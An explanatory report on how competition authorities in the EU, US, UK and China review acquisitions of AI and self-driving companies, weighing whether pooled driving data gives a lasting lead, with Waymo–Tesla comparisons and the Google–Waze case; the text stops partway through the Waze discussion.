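# Acquisitions of AI Companies by Large Platforms and the Information-Monopoly Concern

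## What merger review is and what the information-monopoly concern says

In a merger review, a competition authority examines a company purchase, usually before it closes, to decide whether it would harm competition. Large technology deals tend to come before the same few authorities. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice share the work. The European Commission reviews the bigger deals in the EU, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviews deals in the UK, and the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) reviews them in China.

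The information-monopoly concern is that an acquisition can give a dominant firm a lead in data or knowledge that rivals cannot realistically overcome. It arises with AI companies because AI systems learn from data, and a company that makes maps, dashboard cameras or ride-hailing software collects data as a by-product of its business. A platform that buys such a company gets that data along with the staff and the code.

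Part of the worry comes from the record of past reviews. The CMA's *Merger Assessment Guidelines* (2026) cite the Furman report, a 2019 expert review of digital competition, which found that the five largest digital firms made over 400 acquisitions in the ten years to 2018. Authorities blocked none of them and attached conditions to very few.

### How a review runs

A review normally starts with a notification, the filing in which the parties describe their deal. Whether they have to file depends on size, which the EU measures by turnover, or annual sales. The European Commission's *Mergers procedures* gives two alternative sets of turnover thresholds, and a deal that meets either set has an "EU dimension".

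| Turnover | Main test | Alternative test |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide, all the merging firms together | over €5 billion | over €2.5 billion |
| EU-wide, each of at least two firms | over €250 million | over €100 million |
| In each of at least three member states, all the firms together | no requirement | over €100 million |
| In each of those three states, each of at least two firms | no requirement | over €25 million |

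Deals that are mainly national are an exception. If each firm makes more than two thirds of its EU turnover in the same member state, the deal has no EU dimension and may fall to that country's own authority. Otherwise the parties must notify the Commission and may not carry out the deal until the Commission clears it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Musk was asked why Tesla and SpaceX are still separate companies*, applied the main test to a possible merger of those two firms. Tesla's European car sales alone put it past €250 million. SpaceX publishes no European figure, so outsiders could say only that the deal would very likely need clearance.

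These thresholds are based on sales, so a start-up with a unique dataset but hardly any revenue can fall below them no matter how much the buyer pays. An authority can review such a deal only if it has a call-in power, which lets it examine mergers that nobody had to report.

Whether a US merger must be reported depends first on the value of the deal. *Unit 2. The DOJ/FTC Merger Review Process* (Collins, 2026), a set of lecture notes for law students, gives the current thresholds: deals worth $133.9 million or less need no report, and deals worth more than $535.5 million must be reported unless an exemption applies. For deals in between, the requirement also depends on the size of the two parties. The DOJ and FTC can still challenge a deal that falls below the thresholds or revisit one that has already passed review.

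In the UK, notification is voluntary and the parties may close without waiting, though the CMA can still open a case. The Global Legal Post's *United Kingdom* (2026) notes that digital firms the CMA has designated as having "strategic market status" must instead notify deals worth £25 million or more and wait before closing. In China, according to The Legal 500, parties above the thresholds must notify before closing.

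Most reviews are short. The European Commission has 25 working days for its first phase, and more than 90% of cases end there, generally without conditions. If concerns remain, it opens an in-depth phase of 90 working days, which it can extend by 15 or 20. The American process is similar, though the timetable is looser. According to the FTC's *How Mergers are Reviewed*, the parties to most deals wait 30 days while one of the two agencies takes a first look. An agency that wants to go further issues a "second request" for documents and data. Complying with it is the slowest step, and the agency usually has another 30 days once the parties have done so. The average significant US investigation lasted 7.1 months in 2011 and 2012 and 11.3 months between 2021 and 2024, according to figures from the law firm Dechert cited by Collins.

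In the UK the two phases also differ in how sure the authority has to be. At Phase 1 the CMA asks whether there is a "realistic prospect" of harm, which can mean a likelihood well below 50%. At Phase 2 a group of independent panel members decides instead, and they must find harm more likely than not. So a deal can fail the first phase and pass the second with no change in the facts.

A review can end in four ways:

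- The authority clears the deal.
- It clears the deal subject to remedies, conditions that remove the harm it found. In EU law a remedy that the parties offer is a commitment.
- It blocks the deal. The Commission can do this by its own decision, subject to appeal; the US agencies have to bring a legal case.
- The parties abandon the deal, often because they do not want to spend a year fighting for it.

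Most merger reviews end in approval. The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026) reports that the European Commission approved more than 99% of the cases it reviewed over the past ten years, 95% of them without conditions. Approval is therefore weak evidence about any particular AI deal. The percentages also exclude purchases that companies never proposed because their lawyers advised against them.

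### The legal tests

Section 7 of the US Clayton Act, reproduced in OpenJurist's *15 U.S.C. § 18*, forbids a purchase if its effect "may be substantially to lessen competition" or to tend to create a monopoly. Because of the words "may be", the government has to show that the effect is likely, not that it is certain.

The EU test is whether a merger would significantly impede effective competition, in particular by creating or strengthening a dominant position. On 7 December 2026, the Commission adopted new guidelines on how it applies that test to mergers notified from the start of 2027, according to EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026).

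The UK test is whether the merger has substantially reduced competition in a UK market or can be expected to do so. China's Anti-Monopoly Law has a similar test, which Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026) describes as whether the deal has, or is likely to have, the effect of eliminating or restricting competition.

The four formulas differ less in practice than their wording suggests, but they do differ in their use of market shares. HSF Kramer's *China's merger review guidelines* (2026) says that when merging firms do not compete directly, SAMR generally presumes harm above a 50% share unless the parties can rebut it, and leans toward presuming harm between 35% and 50%. The CMA applies no share threshold when it decides whether a loss of competition is substantial.

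Under any of these tests, an authority needs a theory of harm, which is an account of how the deal would damage competition. It also needs a counterfactual, which is a view of what would probably have happened without the deal. If the target was about to license its data to the buyer anyway, the merger may change very little.

### The basic vocabulary, with self-driving examples

A horizontal merger joins firms that compete in the same market, such as when one robotaxi operator buys another. A vertical merger joins firms at different stages of one supply chain, such as when a robotaxi operator buys a company that makes lidar, the laser sensors that many self-driving cars use to measure distance. Most merger reviews involve horizontal mergers. The CMA says that non-horizontal mergers made up less than 20% of its first-phase cases in recent years.

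Foreclosure means denying rivals an input, data source or sales channel they need, or worsening their access to it. In the lidar example, the merged firm stops selling sensors to other robotaxi operators, or ships them each new model a year late. A remedy might be a promise to supply those operators on unchanged terms for ten years.

Lidar is one part of the self-driving business where a merger could reduce competition. Clifford Chance's *The UK's Autonomous Vehicle Ambition* names mapping and ride-hailing platforms as others where authorities would look for this. A buyer could use either against rivals, by restricting their access to the maps their cars need or to the passengers who book through the app.

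### Three versions of the concern

People who warn of an information monopoly usually worry that the buyer will pool the target's data with its own, learn rivals' secrets through the target, or control a channel that rivals need. One deal can raise all three concerns, but an authority has to make each case separately because the facts that support one may not help prove another.

Merger review relies on a forecast of whether a deal will harm competition. The CMA does not have to predict a specific price rise, quantify the harm, or find a document in which the buyer admits a plan to hurt rivals. In the UK, the standard of proof applies to the CMA's overall conclusion, not to each step in its reasoning.

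#### Pooling data

Suppose a robotaxi company buys a maker of dashboard cameras and trains its driving software on the footage. The software improves, more people ride, the extra rides yield more footage, and the software improves again. The fear is that after enough cycles of this data feedback loop, no rival can catch up.

European regulators have moved towards this argument. The Commission's draft merger guidelines of April 2026 treated data as a source of market power, according to Mondaq's *A new playbook for EU merger control*. Greenberg Traurig's *European Commission publishes draft revised merger guidelines* describes a new stand-alone theory of harm in the same draft, entrenchment of a dominant position, which can arise when a dominant company acquires assets such as data, intellectual property or key distribution channels.

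To make the case, an authority would have to show that the buyer already has market power or could gain it through the deal. It would also have to show that the target's data would make the buyer's product appreciably better, that rivals could not collect, buy or simulate comparable data, and that the resulting lead would last long enough to weaken competition.

The point about comparable data is probably the hardest. Jones Day's *Connected Cars and Autonomous Driving* reports that some plug-in hybrids generate 25 gigabytes of data in an hour, and argues that having the relevant data can give a company a competitive advantage and potentially market power. But if ordinary cars produce data at that rate, large volumes of it are not scarce. An authority has to identify what data a company's rivals lack and why they cannot get it. Whether driving data gives a lasting lead at all is an empirical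 question.

This version of the concern faces a further difficulty of its own, because "better data makes a better product" is also a standard defence of a merger. The CMA recognises "rivalry-enhancing efficiencies", gains that make the merged firm a stronger competitor, which can include a greater ability to innovate. The same improved driving software can therefore be used to argue both for and against a merger. Whether it is a harm or a benefit depends on whether rivals can respond to it or have to give up.

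If the authority does find harm, the matching remedy is a data silo, which keeps the target's data technically separate from the buyer's.

#### Seeing rivals' secrets

Suppose the target sells simulation software to several self-driving developers. To use it, they upload their sensor layouts, their failure cases and perhaps the cities where they plan to launch. One of the developers then buys the supplier. Access to a single rival's launch schedule might be enough for this to matter, even without a large dataset.

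Competitively sensitive information is a rival's non-public plans, designs, prices or customer details that could be used against that rival. The CMA describes two ways access to it can harm competition. The merged firm can compete less hard, because it knows how little it needs to do to stay just ahead. Rivals may also innovate less if they expect the buyer to see their work early.

An authority would have to show that the target holds such information, or will come to hold it, and that the buyer competes with the firms that provided it. The information also has to be current and specific enough to change what the buyer does. For example, a rival's chip design for next year may be useful to the buyer even if its prices from last year are not. Finally, the authority would have to show that the acquisition would affect competition in the market as a whole, not just one customer.

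The usual remedy is a firewall, a rule that stops one part of a firm from passing confidential information to another. Customers can also protect themselves by telling the supplier less or by leaving, so the concern is weaker where good alternatives exist. Without such alternatives, customers get a worse service because they are afraid to use it fully.

#### Controlling a channel

Here the harm comes from the buyer's ability to withhold map data, an AI model, or a ride-hailing app's passengers from rivals. This is ordinary foreclosure, and authorities have a settled method for assessing it. The CMA asks whether the merged firm could harm rivals, whether it would have an incentive to do so, and whether the harm would substantially lessen competition overall. HSF Kramer finds the same three questions in the Chinese and EU guidelines.

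The merged firm's ability to harm rivals by restricting an input depends on how much they need it and how easily they could get it elsewhere. Besides refusing outright to supply it, the firm could raise the price, delay upgrades, limit access to data, or shut down the software interfaces through which rivals' systems connect.

The merged firm has an incentive to cut off rivals if doing so would increase its profit. Suppose a robotaxi operator buys a map supplier that earns $20 million a year from selling to the operator's rivals. Cutting them off would cost the merged firm that $20 million. If it gained two million extra rides a year as a result, the cut-off would be unprofitable at a profit of $8 per ride ($16 million) but profitable at $12 ($24 million). Real cases rarely have such clear numbers, and the CMA compares the relative size of gains and losses without trying to calculate each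 one exactly. It also considers longer-term aims, such as removing a future threat or gaining access to customer data, which can make a short-term loss worthwhile.

The effect on competition is a separate test. If enough strong rivals make their own maps, cutting off a few weak rivals may leave the market as competitive as before.

The matching remedy for this version of the concern is a promise of continued access. When the CMA assesses a merged company's ability to harm rivals, however, it is unlikely to give supply contracts much weight, because they may not cover every rival or every method of harm, and they expire.

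### Why "information monopoly" is not a legal category

None of the four legal tests contains the phrase "information monopoly". An authority cannot block a deal just because the buyer would hold too much information. It has to develop that concern into a theory of harm and show a loss of competition in some market, such as robotaxi rides or driving software. A firm can own a dataset that nobody else has and still face strong rivals in everything it sells.

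The closest statutory language is the second half of the American test, which covers mergers that may tend to create a monopoly. Lande, Newman and Slaughter (2025) argue in *The Forgotten Anti-Monopoly Law* that courts, agencies and scholars have almost entirely overlooked that clause. Reviving it might help the government stop a dominant firm from adding to its lead. But the statute ties the monopoly to a "line of commerce", so a monopoly of information alone would still not meet the test.

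Privacy is a separate question. Data-protection law governs what a company may do with information about people, whether or not it buys another company. According to Clifford Chance, Europe's General Data Protection Regulation requires self-driving firms, among other things, to have a lawful basis for processing personal data, to be open with users, and to carry out a formal impact assessment for high-risk uses such as large-scale monitoring. A merger of two small firms in a crowded market could expose millions of location histories without affecting competition. Conversely, a buyer could shut out rivals by withholding sensor-calibration data, which contain no personal information.

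The two questions overlap when companies compete on privacy. The CMA counts a digital service's level of privacy as part of its quality. If two companies with dashboard-camera apps attract users by promising to delete footage after a day, and one buys the other and drops the promise, users lose a protection that competition gave them. The CMA can treat that loss much like a price rise, and would need the same kind of evidence to support the claim.

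## Whether more driving data gives a lasting lead

Whether pooled driving data would give a buyer a lasting lead depends on how much the software improves with more miles and whether rivals can compete without that data.

Waymo, the robotaxi business of Google's parent Alphabet, has driven hundreds of millions of miles with nobody at the wheel. Tesla has a newer robotaxi fleet, but it also collects data from billions of miles that its software drives in customers' own cars under their supervision.

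### How the loop works and where it can break

Waymo calls its data feedback loop a flywheel. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) outlines the loop, and its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains how it works. Other fleets probably go through much the same steps.

The loop begins with cars recording what their sensors pick up. A large fleet cannot upload all of this data to the developer. At Jones Day's figure of 25 gigabytes an hour, a million cars driving an hour a day would produce 25 million gigabytes daily. So the developer has to decide in advance what the cars should keep, and may discard data it later needs. The type of sensor also matters. Waymo combines cameras, lidar and radar, so an acquisition target's dashboard-camera footage would give it only part of what its own cars record.

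Next the developer looks for the few useful seconds of driving, because most driving is uneventful and adds little to a model. Waymo flags poor driving with an AI system called the Critic and with feedback from riders and communities. A developer can miss mistakes that have no visible consequence, such as a car passing a cyclist too closely without hitting them. With supervised cars, the developer can also look at the moments when the driver takes over, but people take over for many reasons, including impatience.

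The clips then need labels that identify what was in the scene and how the car should have behaved. Waymo labels the clips with automatic software. Where its car drove badly, it also generates a better manoeuvre, because the recording does not show the correct one. A systematic labelling error can be worse than a missing clip, since retraining builds the error into the next model.

Retraining on more data helps only if the model is large enough to learn from it, but the model also has to run on the car's computer in real time. Waymo therefore trains large "teacher" models and compresses them into smaller "student" models for the car. A new model can still be worse at something the old one did well.

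Before release, Waymo tests the new model in simulation and puts it through a safety review. A model that is better on average can still fail these checks because of one dangerous behavior. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that safe deployment at scale takes more than better AI, since even the best models hallucinate.

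The step from a better model to more miles is probably the least reliable in the loop, because it depends on commercial factors. Riders also care about price, waiting time and where the service goes. Once they feel safe, a further drop in the crash rate may attract few more of them. Growth also requires cars, depots and permits. Kothari reports in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that most of Tesla's robotaxis operate in Texas and Florida, where the rules are looser than in other states. A fleet can therefore grow because the rules allow it, even if the loop contributes little.

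A merger adds data at the start of this chain. If a later step is holding the buyer back, the extra data helps little.

### Diminishing returns and rare events

Researchers often describe the effect of more data with a formula of this kind:

error = floor + k × D^(−b)

D is the amount of data, and the floor is the error that would remain with unlimited data. The second term is the reducible error, which more data can remove. The constant k sets its size, and b sets how fast it shrinks as D grows.

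Take b = 0.25 as an illustration. Doubling the data then cuts the reducible error by about 16%, and halving the error takes sixteen times as much data. Now let a company with 100 units of data buy a target that has 10, while a smaller rival has only 1. With k set at 1, the possible outcomes are:

| Who gets the target's data | Buyer's reducible error | Rival's reducible error | Rival's error as a multiple of the buyer's |
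|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.316 | 1.000 | 3.2 |
| The buyer | 0.309 | 1.000 | 3.2 |
| The rival | 0.316 | 0.549 | 1.7 |
| Both, under licence | 0.309 | 0.549 | 1.8 |

The purchase cuts the buyer's reducible error by about 2%, while the same data would have cut the rival's by about 45%. Any harm may therefore come mostly from the rival not getting the data, and an authority that measures only how much the buyer's product improves could miss it. But if the target was never going to sell to anyone else, the merger barely changes the gap between the buyer and the rival.

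The value of b here is made up, but the lopsided pattern does not depend on it. With b = 0.5, the two cuts would be about 5% and 70%. The formula also treats every unit of data as equally useful, so it overstates the value of a target's data when its cars carry different sensors. A high floor shrinks the gap that customers notice. With a floor of 1 on this scale, the rival's total error before the deal would be about 1.5 times the buyer's, instead of 3.2 times.

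An average error also hides how a system handles the rare events that make driving hard. If an event occurs once per 10 million miles, a fleet driving 30 million miles a day will encounter it three times a day on average, while one driving 20,000 miles a day will encounter it once every 500 days. Collecting a hundred examples would take the larger fleet about a month and the smaller one 137 years. A company with more ordinary driving data than it can use can therefore still benefit from a larger fleet. Its lead on any one event ends once a rival has enough examples too, but it can still lead on rarer events.

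### What the measurements show

The most detailed public measurement comes from Waymo researchers. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models to predict how cars, pedestrians and cyclists would move over the next 11 seconds, given the previous 5. The data covered 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers, and excluded miles driven by the software.

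Prediction error fell as a power law when the team increased computing power, data and model size together. In a power law, each tenfold increase cuts the error by the same proportion. A curve with a constant floor fitted the results better than one without:

error = floor + a × C^b

This has the same form as the data formula, except that C is computing power and the fitted b is negative. The study does not state a separate exponent for data, so an authority cannot use it to estimate the value of an extra million miles. It does show that data and computing power have to grow together. By its estimates, the best model for ten times the computing power is about 4.3 times as large and trained on about 2.8 times as much data. A buyer with plenty of computing power may therefore get more out of a target's recordings than a rival with less.

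Driving models also seem to need a lot of data. With the same computing budget, the best driving models were about 50 times smaller than the best language models and needed far more training data relative to their size. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect this is partly because models need many examples to learn uncommon driving behaviour.

The team also checked whether better prediction meant better driving. It put the models in control of a car in 30-second simulated scenes and counted a failure when the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Failures also fell with scale, but Baniodeh and colleagues warn that their tests span too narrow a range to establish a power law for driving performance. They also don't know whether the floor reflects real unpredictability in how people behave or comes from the limited dataset, overlapping examples and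 simplified descriptions of each scene. In the second case, richer data would lower it.

In a smaller experiment in the study, the team trained models only on the movements of other road users, then tested how well the models predicted the movements of Waymo's own car. Ten observed miles were worth two to three miles of demonstration by Waymo's drivers. This ratio gives a rough idea of what a buyer could gain from a dashboard-camera company's footage of other people's driving. It probably overstates the gain, because Waymo's own sensors recorded all the data. A buyer would have to pool data from different vehicle platforms, which Baniodeh and colleagues leave to future work.

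Other studies find broadly similar curves. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) cites one that found a power law and another that found roughly log-linear gains, where each doubling of the data improves the score by about the same amount. In the paper's own tests, more data helped more when models were also trained to predict how a scene will unfold. Large archives of driving data could become more valuable as such methods spread.

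The choice of data matters as well as the amount. According to *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues found that adding rare scenarios improved a model more than adding randomly chosen ones. *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* (Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that sorts driving data into groups, estimates how much each group improves the model's scores, and repeatedly adds data from the group with the largest estimated gain. The method beat the alternatives it was tested against with up to 80% less data.

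This helps a small fleet get further with the data it has. It also helps a large fleet, because a developer can only select rare events that somebody has recorded.

### What the economic models predict

Some economic theory supports the fear that markets built on data end in monopoly. *Competing with Big Data* (Prüfer and Schottmüller, 2021) models two firms that repeatedly decide how much to invest in innovation. The key assumption is that a firm with more data about its users can produce better quality at lower cost. A firm that gets ahead can therefore improve more cheaply, which brings it more users and more data. In the model, the market tips towards monopoly under very mild conditions, and afterwards neither firm has much incentive to innovate.

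An early version of *Competing with Big Data* names self-driving cars as one of these markets, along with search engines and maps. The 2017 version describes a domino effect, in which a firm that dominates one market uses its position to take over a connected one. It also finds that the market does not necessarily tip if competitors share their user information. Prüfer later developed this finding into a proposal for compulsory sharing, in *Competition Policy and Data Sharing on Data-driven Markets*.

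Self-driving only partly fits the model's key assumption that data come from customers. A search engine needs users to learn what people click on, but a self-driving developer can collect data with test drivers before it has any customers. Test drivers collected the data for Waymo's scaling study. Much of what the cars record is also about other road users, not the passengers. Because this weakens the link between customers and data, the market may be less likely to tip. The link is stronger if the most useful data come from driverless trips, since few companies can afford to run those on a large scale without paying riders.

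*Data‐enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2023) also models firms that improve their products with customer data, but its results are more conditional. It distinguishes across-user learning, in which a firm pools data from different customers to improve the product for all of them, from within-user learning, in which the product adapts to one customer through repeated use. How far either gives a lasting advantage depends on the shape of the learning curve, whether one firm learns better than another, how much data each has already accumulated, and what customers believe. Hagiu and Wright's 2020 working paper also points out that this learning makes customers willing to pay more, whereas traditional learning in a factory lowers costs.

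Robotaxis rely mainly on across-user learning. Data from a near miss in Phoenix can improve a later ride in Los Angeles for any passenger. But a passenger who switches to another operator loses little personalization, so across-user learning does not tie customers to a firm as within-user learning can.

Hagiu (2024), in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, contrasts this with an ordinary network effect, in which each new customer directly makes the product more valuable to the others. A new robotaxi customer helps the others only if the extra data leads to better driving. In *Data-enabled learning*, Hagiu and Wright say that such data effects are usually weaker than ordinary network effects and less likely to lock customers in. In *When Data Creates Competitive Advantage*, written for managers, they say that people mostly "grossly overestimate the advantage that data confers".

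They also disagree with Prüfer about compulsory data sharing, which they think can hurt customers. One possible reason is that firms charge less early on to win customers and their data. A firm that has to hand the data to its rivals has less reason to offer those low prices.

De Cornière and Taylor's *Data-Driven Mergers* probably offers the most useful model for merger review. In the model, one market generates data that firms in a second market can use. If the data improve the second product, a merger benefits consumers in both markets when independent firms could not have traded the data, but harms them when such trade was possible.

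Suppose a robotaxi operator buys a dashboard-camera company. If privacy rules or contracts would have stopped the company from selling its footage to anyone, the merger could allow unused data to be used, provided the new owner may lawfully use it. The purchase is more worrying if the company could have licensed the footage to several operators. The case against letting one operator buy the supplier is therefore stronger when the market for driving data works well.

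The result changes if the buyer uses the data to charge each customer as much as that person will pay. Consumers then gain in the market that generates the data and lose in the market that uses it, so camera buyers might get a better deal while robotaxi riders pay more. In *Data and Competition*, de Cornière and Taylor extend the analysis to other uses, such as targeted advertising, and again find that the merger's effect depends partly on whether firms could trade data without merging.

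These are all theoretical results. None of the models estimates how fast learning levels off in self-driving, and much depends on that.

### Does the firm with the most miles lead?

Tesla's driver-assistance system has covered about 37 times as many miles as Waymo's driverless cars, but with a person supervising. By May 2026, customers using the system, Full Self-Driving (FSD) Supervised, had covered more than 10 billion miles and were adding about 29 million a day, according to Carscoops. Waymo's safety data hub lists 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026.

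| Fleet | Miles so far | Recent miles a day | Average wait for an event met once per 10 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, no human driver | 271.3 million (June 2026) | 557,000 (spring 2026) | 18 days |
| Tesla robotaxis | over 10 million (December 2026) | 230,000 (early December 2026) | 43 days |
| Tesla customers supervising FSD | over 10 billion (May 2026) | 29 million (May 2026) | 8 hours |

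Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that safe unsupervised driving needs roughly 10 billion miles of training data, according to CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026). He had earlier suggested 6 billion, according to Electrek. Tesla passed 10 billion in the spring, but its customers still had to watch the road. In October the company moved its target for unsupervised driving in customers' cars to the second quarter of 2027, and only inside its robotaxi zones (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*).

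Waymo leads in driverless miles, though the gap seems to be narrowing fast. In October, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) compared Waymo's spring average of 3.90 million miles a week with 558,000 in Tesla's best week, a ratio of seven to one. Tesla had just passed Waymo in Austin, by 438,000 miles to 406,000, but only when Tesla's latest week was compared with Waymo's average from months earlier.

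*特斯拉Robotaxi车队累计行驶里程超1609万公里* (常岩CY, 2026) reports that Tesla's own counter showed 370,793 kilometres a day by early December, or about 1.6 million miles a week. Waymo's spring average was only 2.4 times as high, though Waymo has probably also grown since. Kothari could not establish whether Tesla's 10-million-mile total includes trips with a human supervisor.

Waymo has much stronger safety evidence. On its hub, the company reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance. It reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury, at 0.67 per million miles compared with 3.77 for human drivers. These are Waymo's own figures, and it acknowledges that no comparison with human drivers is perfect. For example, the human benchmark leaves out freeways. Another limit is that the cars travel only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

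Independent work broadly supports Waymo. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Austin, however, Waymo's crash rate was higher than that of human drivers.

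Tesla's figures are harder to interpret. Electrek cites the company's claim of one major collision per 5.3 million miles under FSD (Supervised), against one per 660,000 for the average US driver, and reports that experts object to the way Tesla counts crashes. Tesla's *Article 39*, a page of evidence for regulatory exemptions, reports 74–84% fewer activations of automatic emergency braking under FSD than in manually driven Teslas, a comparison the company considers more valid. But all these figures are for software supervised by a human, so they do not show how safely the software would drive alone.

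The early record of Tesla's robotaxis is thin. The Austin fleet reported 14 crashes in roughly 800,000 miles through February 2026, which Electrek estimates is about four times the human rate. That comparison is shaky because robotaxi operators must report even minor damage, while human drivers often report nothing. In July, Tesla reported "zero notable incidents" over 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles (Compton, 2026). Human drivers in Waymo's cities would be expected to have only about 1.4 injury crashes over that distance, so a clean record does not prove much.

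Tesla has the most driving miles, but Waymo leads in driverless service so far. Waymo also has the most driverless miles, though these may not be the cause of its lead. Other possible causes are its early start, as a Google project in 2009, and its use of lidar and detailed maps, where Tesla relies on cameras. Waymo may also have accumulated more driverless miles because its software was good enough earlier.

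Waymo's results by city do not show a simple link between miles and safety either. By June, it had driven 92 million miles in Phoenix, with 0.56 injury crashes per million miles, and 21 million in Austin, with 0.52. Roads differ between cities, but the most likely explanation is that Waymo applies most of what it has already learned when it enters a new one.

According to Kothari, Tesla began with 10 to 12 robotaxis in June 2025 and now has more than 1,300. This growth may be a delayed result of Tesla's billions of supervised miles, which would favour firms with large customer fleets. Or it may show that a late entrant can expand quickly despite having far fewer driverless miles than the leader. The mileage figures alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

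### The case against a lasting data lead

Critics of the information-monopoly concern have two good arguments. If returns to driving data diminish, each additional mile the leader pays for improves its software less, while a newcomer gains a lot from its first few million miles. Many firms can also hold the same data at once, which is not true of most scarce inputs. For example, ten companies can film the same junction without using it up.

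A dataset can be useful without being enormous. Waymo's scaling study used 5.6 million miles of driving, which its driverless fleet now covers in about ten days. An entrant with 100 test cars, each driving 150 miles a day, could drive as many miles in about a year. Researchers can start sooner with public collections such as the Waymo Open Motion Dataset.

Simulation weakens the argument from rare events. Waymo can use written instructions to change the weather, time of day or traffic in a real scene and generate matching camera and lidar data. Its simulated traffic reacts when the test car brakes or swerves, unlike traffic in a replayed recording. The company examines millions of road miles a week but tens of billions in simulation. A small developer with a good simulator could run a rare event thousands of times overnight instead of waiting 500 days for it to happen.

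General-purpose AI models can also substitute for some driving data. Waymo trains part of its system using Gemini, Google's AI model, whose broader training helps with scenes that are very rare on the road. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is on fire, and the model can suggest another route even though the lanes around the vehicle may be clear.

New competitors keep appearing. In January 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia drew attention with plans to work on self-driving with carmakers. CleanTechnica reports that Tesla's supporters dismissed the threat because Nvidia would be far behind on real-world training. But Nvidia researchers co-wrote the method that needed up to 80% less data. If such methods work in real cars, having data from fewer miles of driving may matter less than those supporters assumed.

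The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that many supposed winners of the early internet collapsed or fell behind. In 2001 a trade magazine described eBay as "unstoppable", but by 2016 eBay's net revenue was only about 7% of Amazon's. Hagiu and Wright are more sympathetic to the idea of a data advantage, but they also say in *Is knowledge power?* that learning from data does not guarantee a lasting barrier to entry.

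The eBay example shows that a leader can lose its position, but it is weak evidence about data, and Amazon is not a reassuring example of open competition. Public datasets help an entrant begin, but their owners choose what to release and can restrict commercial use. Many firms can hold the same recording only if its owner shares it, so a purchase can still take useful data off the market. Because extra data helps a firm less the more it already has, a small rival loses more from such a purchase than the buyer gains.

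Waymo disagrees with the critics about simulation. It says there is "no substitute" for fully autonomous miles, because driving without a human reveals situations that simulators and supervised cars may miss. Waymo has an obvious interest in saying this, since it has more of these miles than its rivals, but the argument is reasonable. A simulator has to predict correctly how people react, and its makers need real driving to check it. They can produce many variations on a known event, but they may not think of an event that nobody has seen. Simulation therefore probably reduces a data lead but doesn't remove it.

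Gemini also complicates the critics' case. It reduces Waymo's need for road data, but Waymo gets it from its parent company, one of the large platforms at issue. Other developers can use other models, but whether those work as well in a car is a separate question from who has driven the most miles.

Companies also need real-world miles to prove that a car is safe, which simulation cannot do. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles. Even with no such crashes, a new operator would need to drive about 14 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower. That would take almost two years at 20,000 miles a day, while Waymo drove that distance every 26 days in the spring. The lead lasts only until a rival has driven enough miles. A buyer also can't acquire much of it, because miles that a target drove with different software are weak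 evidence about the safety of the buyer's software.

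## Waze, Mobileye, Zoox and Autotalks: purchases of driving companies

Between 2013 and 2025, four large technology firms bought companies whose products help people or machines drive. Google bought Waze, a navigation app; Intel bought Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems; Amazon bought Zoox, a robotaxi developer; and Qualcomm bought Autotalks, a designer of chips that let cars exchange radio messages. Authorities published detailed reasoning on the Waze and Autotalks deals, but almost nothing on Mobileye and Zoox.

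### Google and Waze

Waze is an Israeli company with a free app that gives drivers turn-by-turn directions. It built its maps from the routes recorded by users' phones and from users' reports of accidents and jams. Its maps became more up to date as more people drove with the app.

Google bought Waze on 11 June 2013 for $966 million, according to the Office of Fair Trading (OFT)'s *Completed acquisition by Motorola Mobility Holding (Google, Inc.) of Waze Mobile Limited* (2013). The OFT handled first-phase merger reviews in the UK before the CMA took over. In August, Google began showing Waze users' incident reports in Google Maps, so the two companies were already pooling data when the OFT opened its inquiry on 5 September.

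Google and Waze argued that the OFT had no power to review the deal, because both apps were free and giving them away was not an economic activity. The OFT rejected this because, in its view, a business needs only to aim to make money, and a stricter rule would put loss-making start-ups beyond merger control. Nor did Waze need to have large sales, since UK law allowed the OFT to rely on the two firms' combined share of the supply of navigation apps for mobile devices, which was above 25%.

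The OFT considered a horizontal theory of harm. It asked whether Google, by buying Waze, had removed a growing and inventive rival and so had less reason to improve its own maps. It compared the acquisition with a counterfactual in which Waze stayed independent.

The evidence on how closely Waze and Google Maps competed in 2013 was mixed. Google may have had more than half of the UK market and Apple up to 30%. The merging companies said people used Waze for the daily commute and Google Maps to find somewhere new, but the Office of Fair Trading (OFT) thought people often used them for the same thing. Apple had recommended Waze to its customers in September 2012 while it fixed its own map app after a bad launch. But Waze's map of the UK was still poor. An analysis had found that its data for some American cities was good, but nobody had done the same analysis for British cities.

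Waze's potential was harder to judge. It had launched in the UK in January 2010, and by August 2013 it had between 500,000 and four million registered users there (the OFT published only a range). Someone told the OFT that mapping was a "positive feedback business", referring to the data feedback loop. Google and Waze replied that Waze had no such advantage, because so many smartphone owners did not use it.

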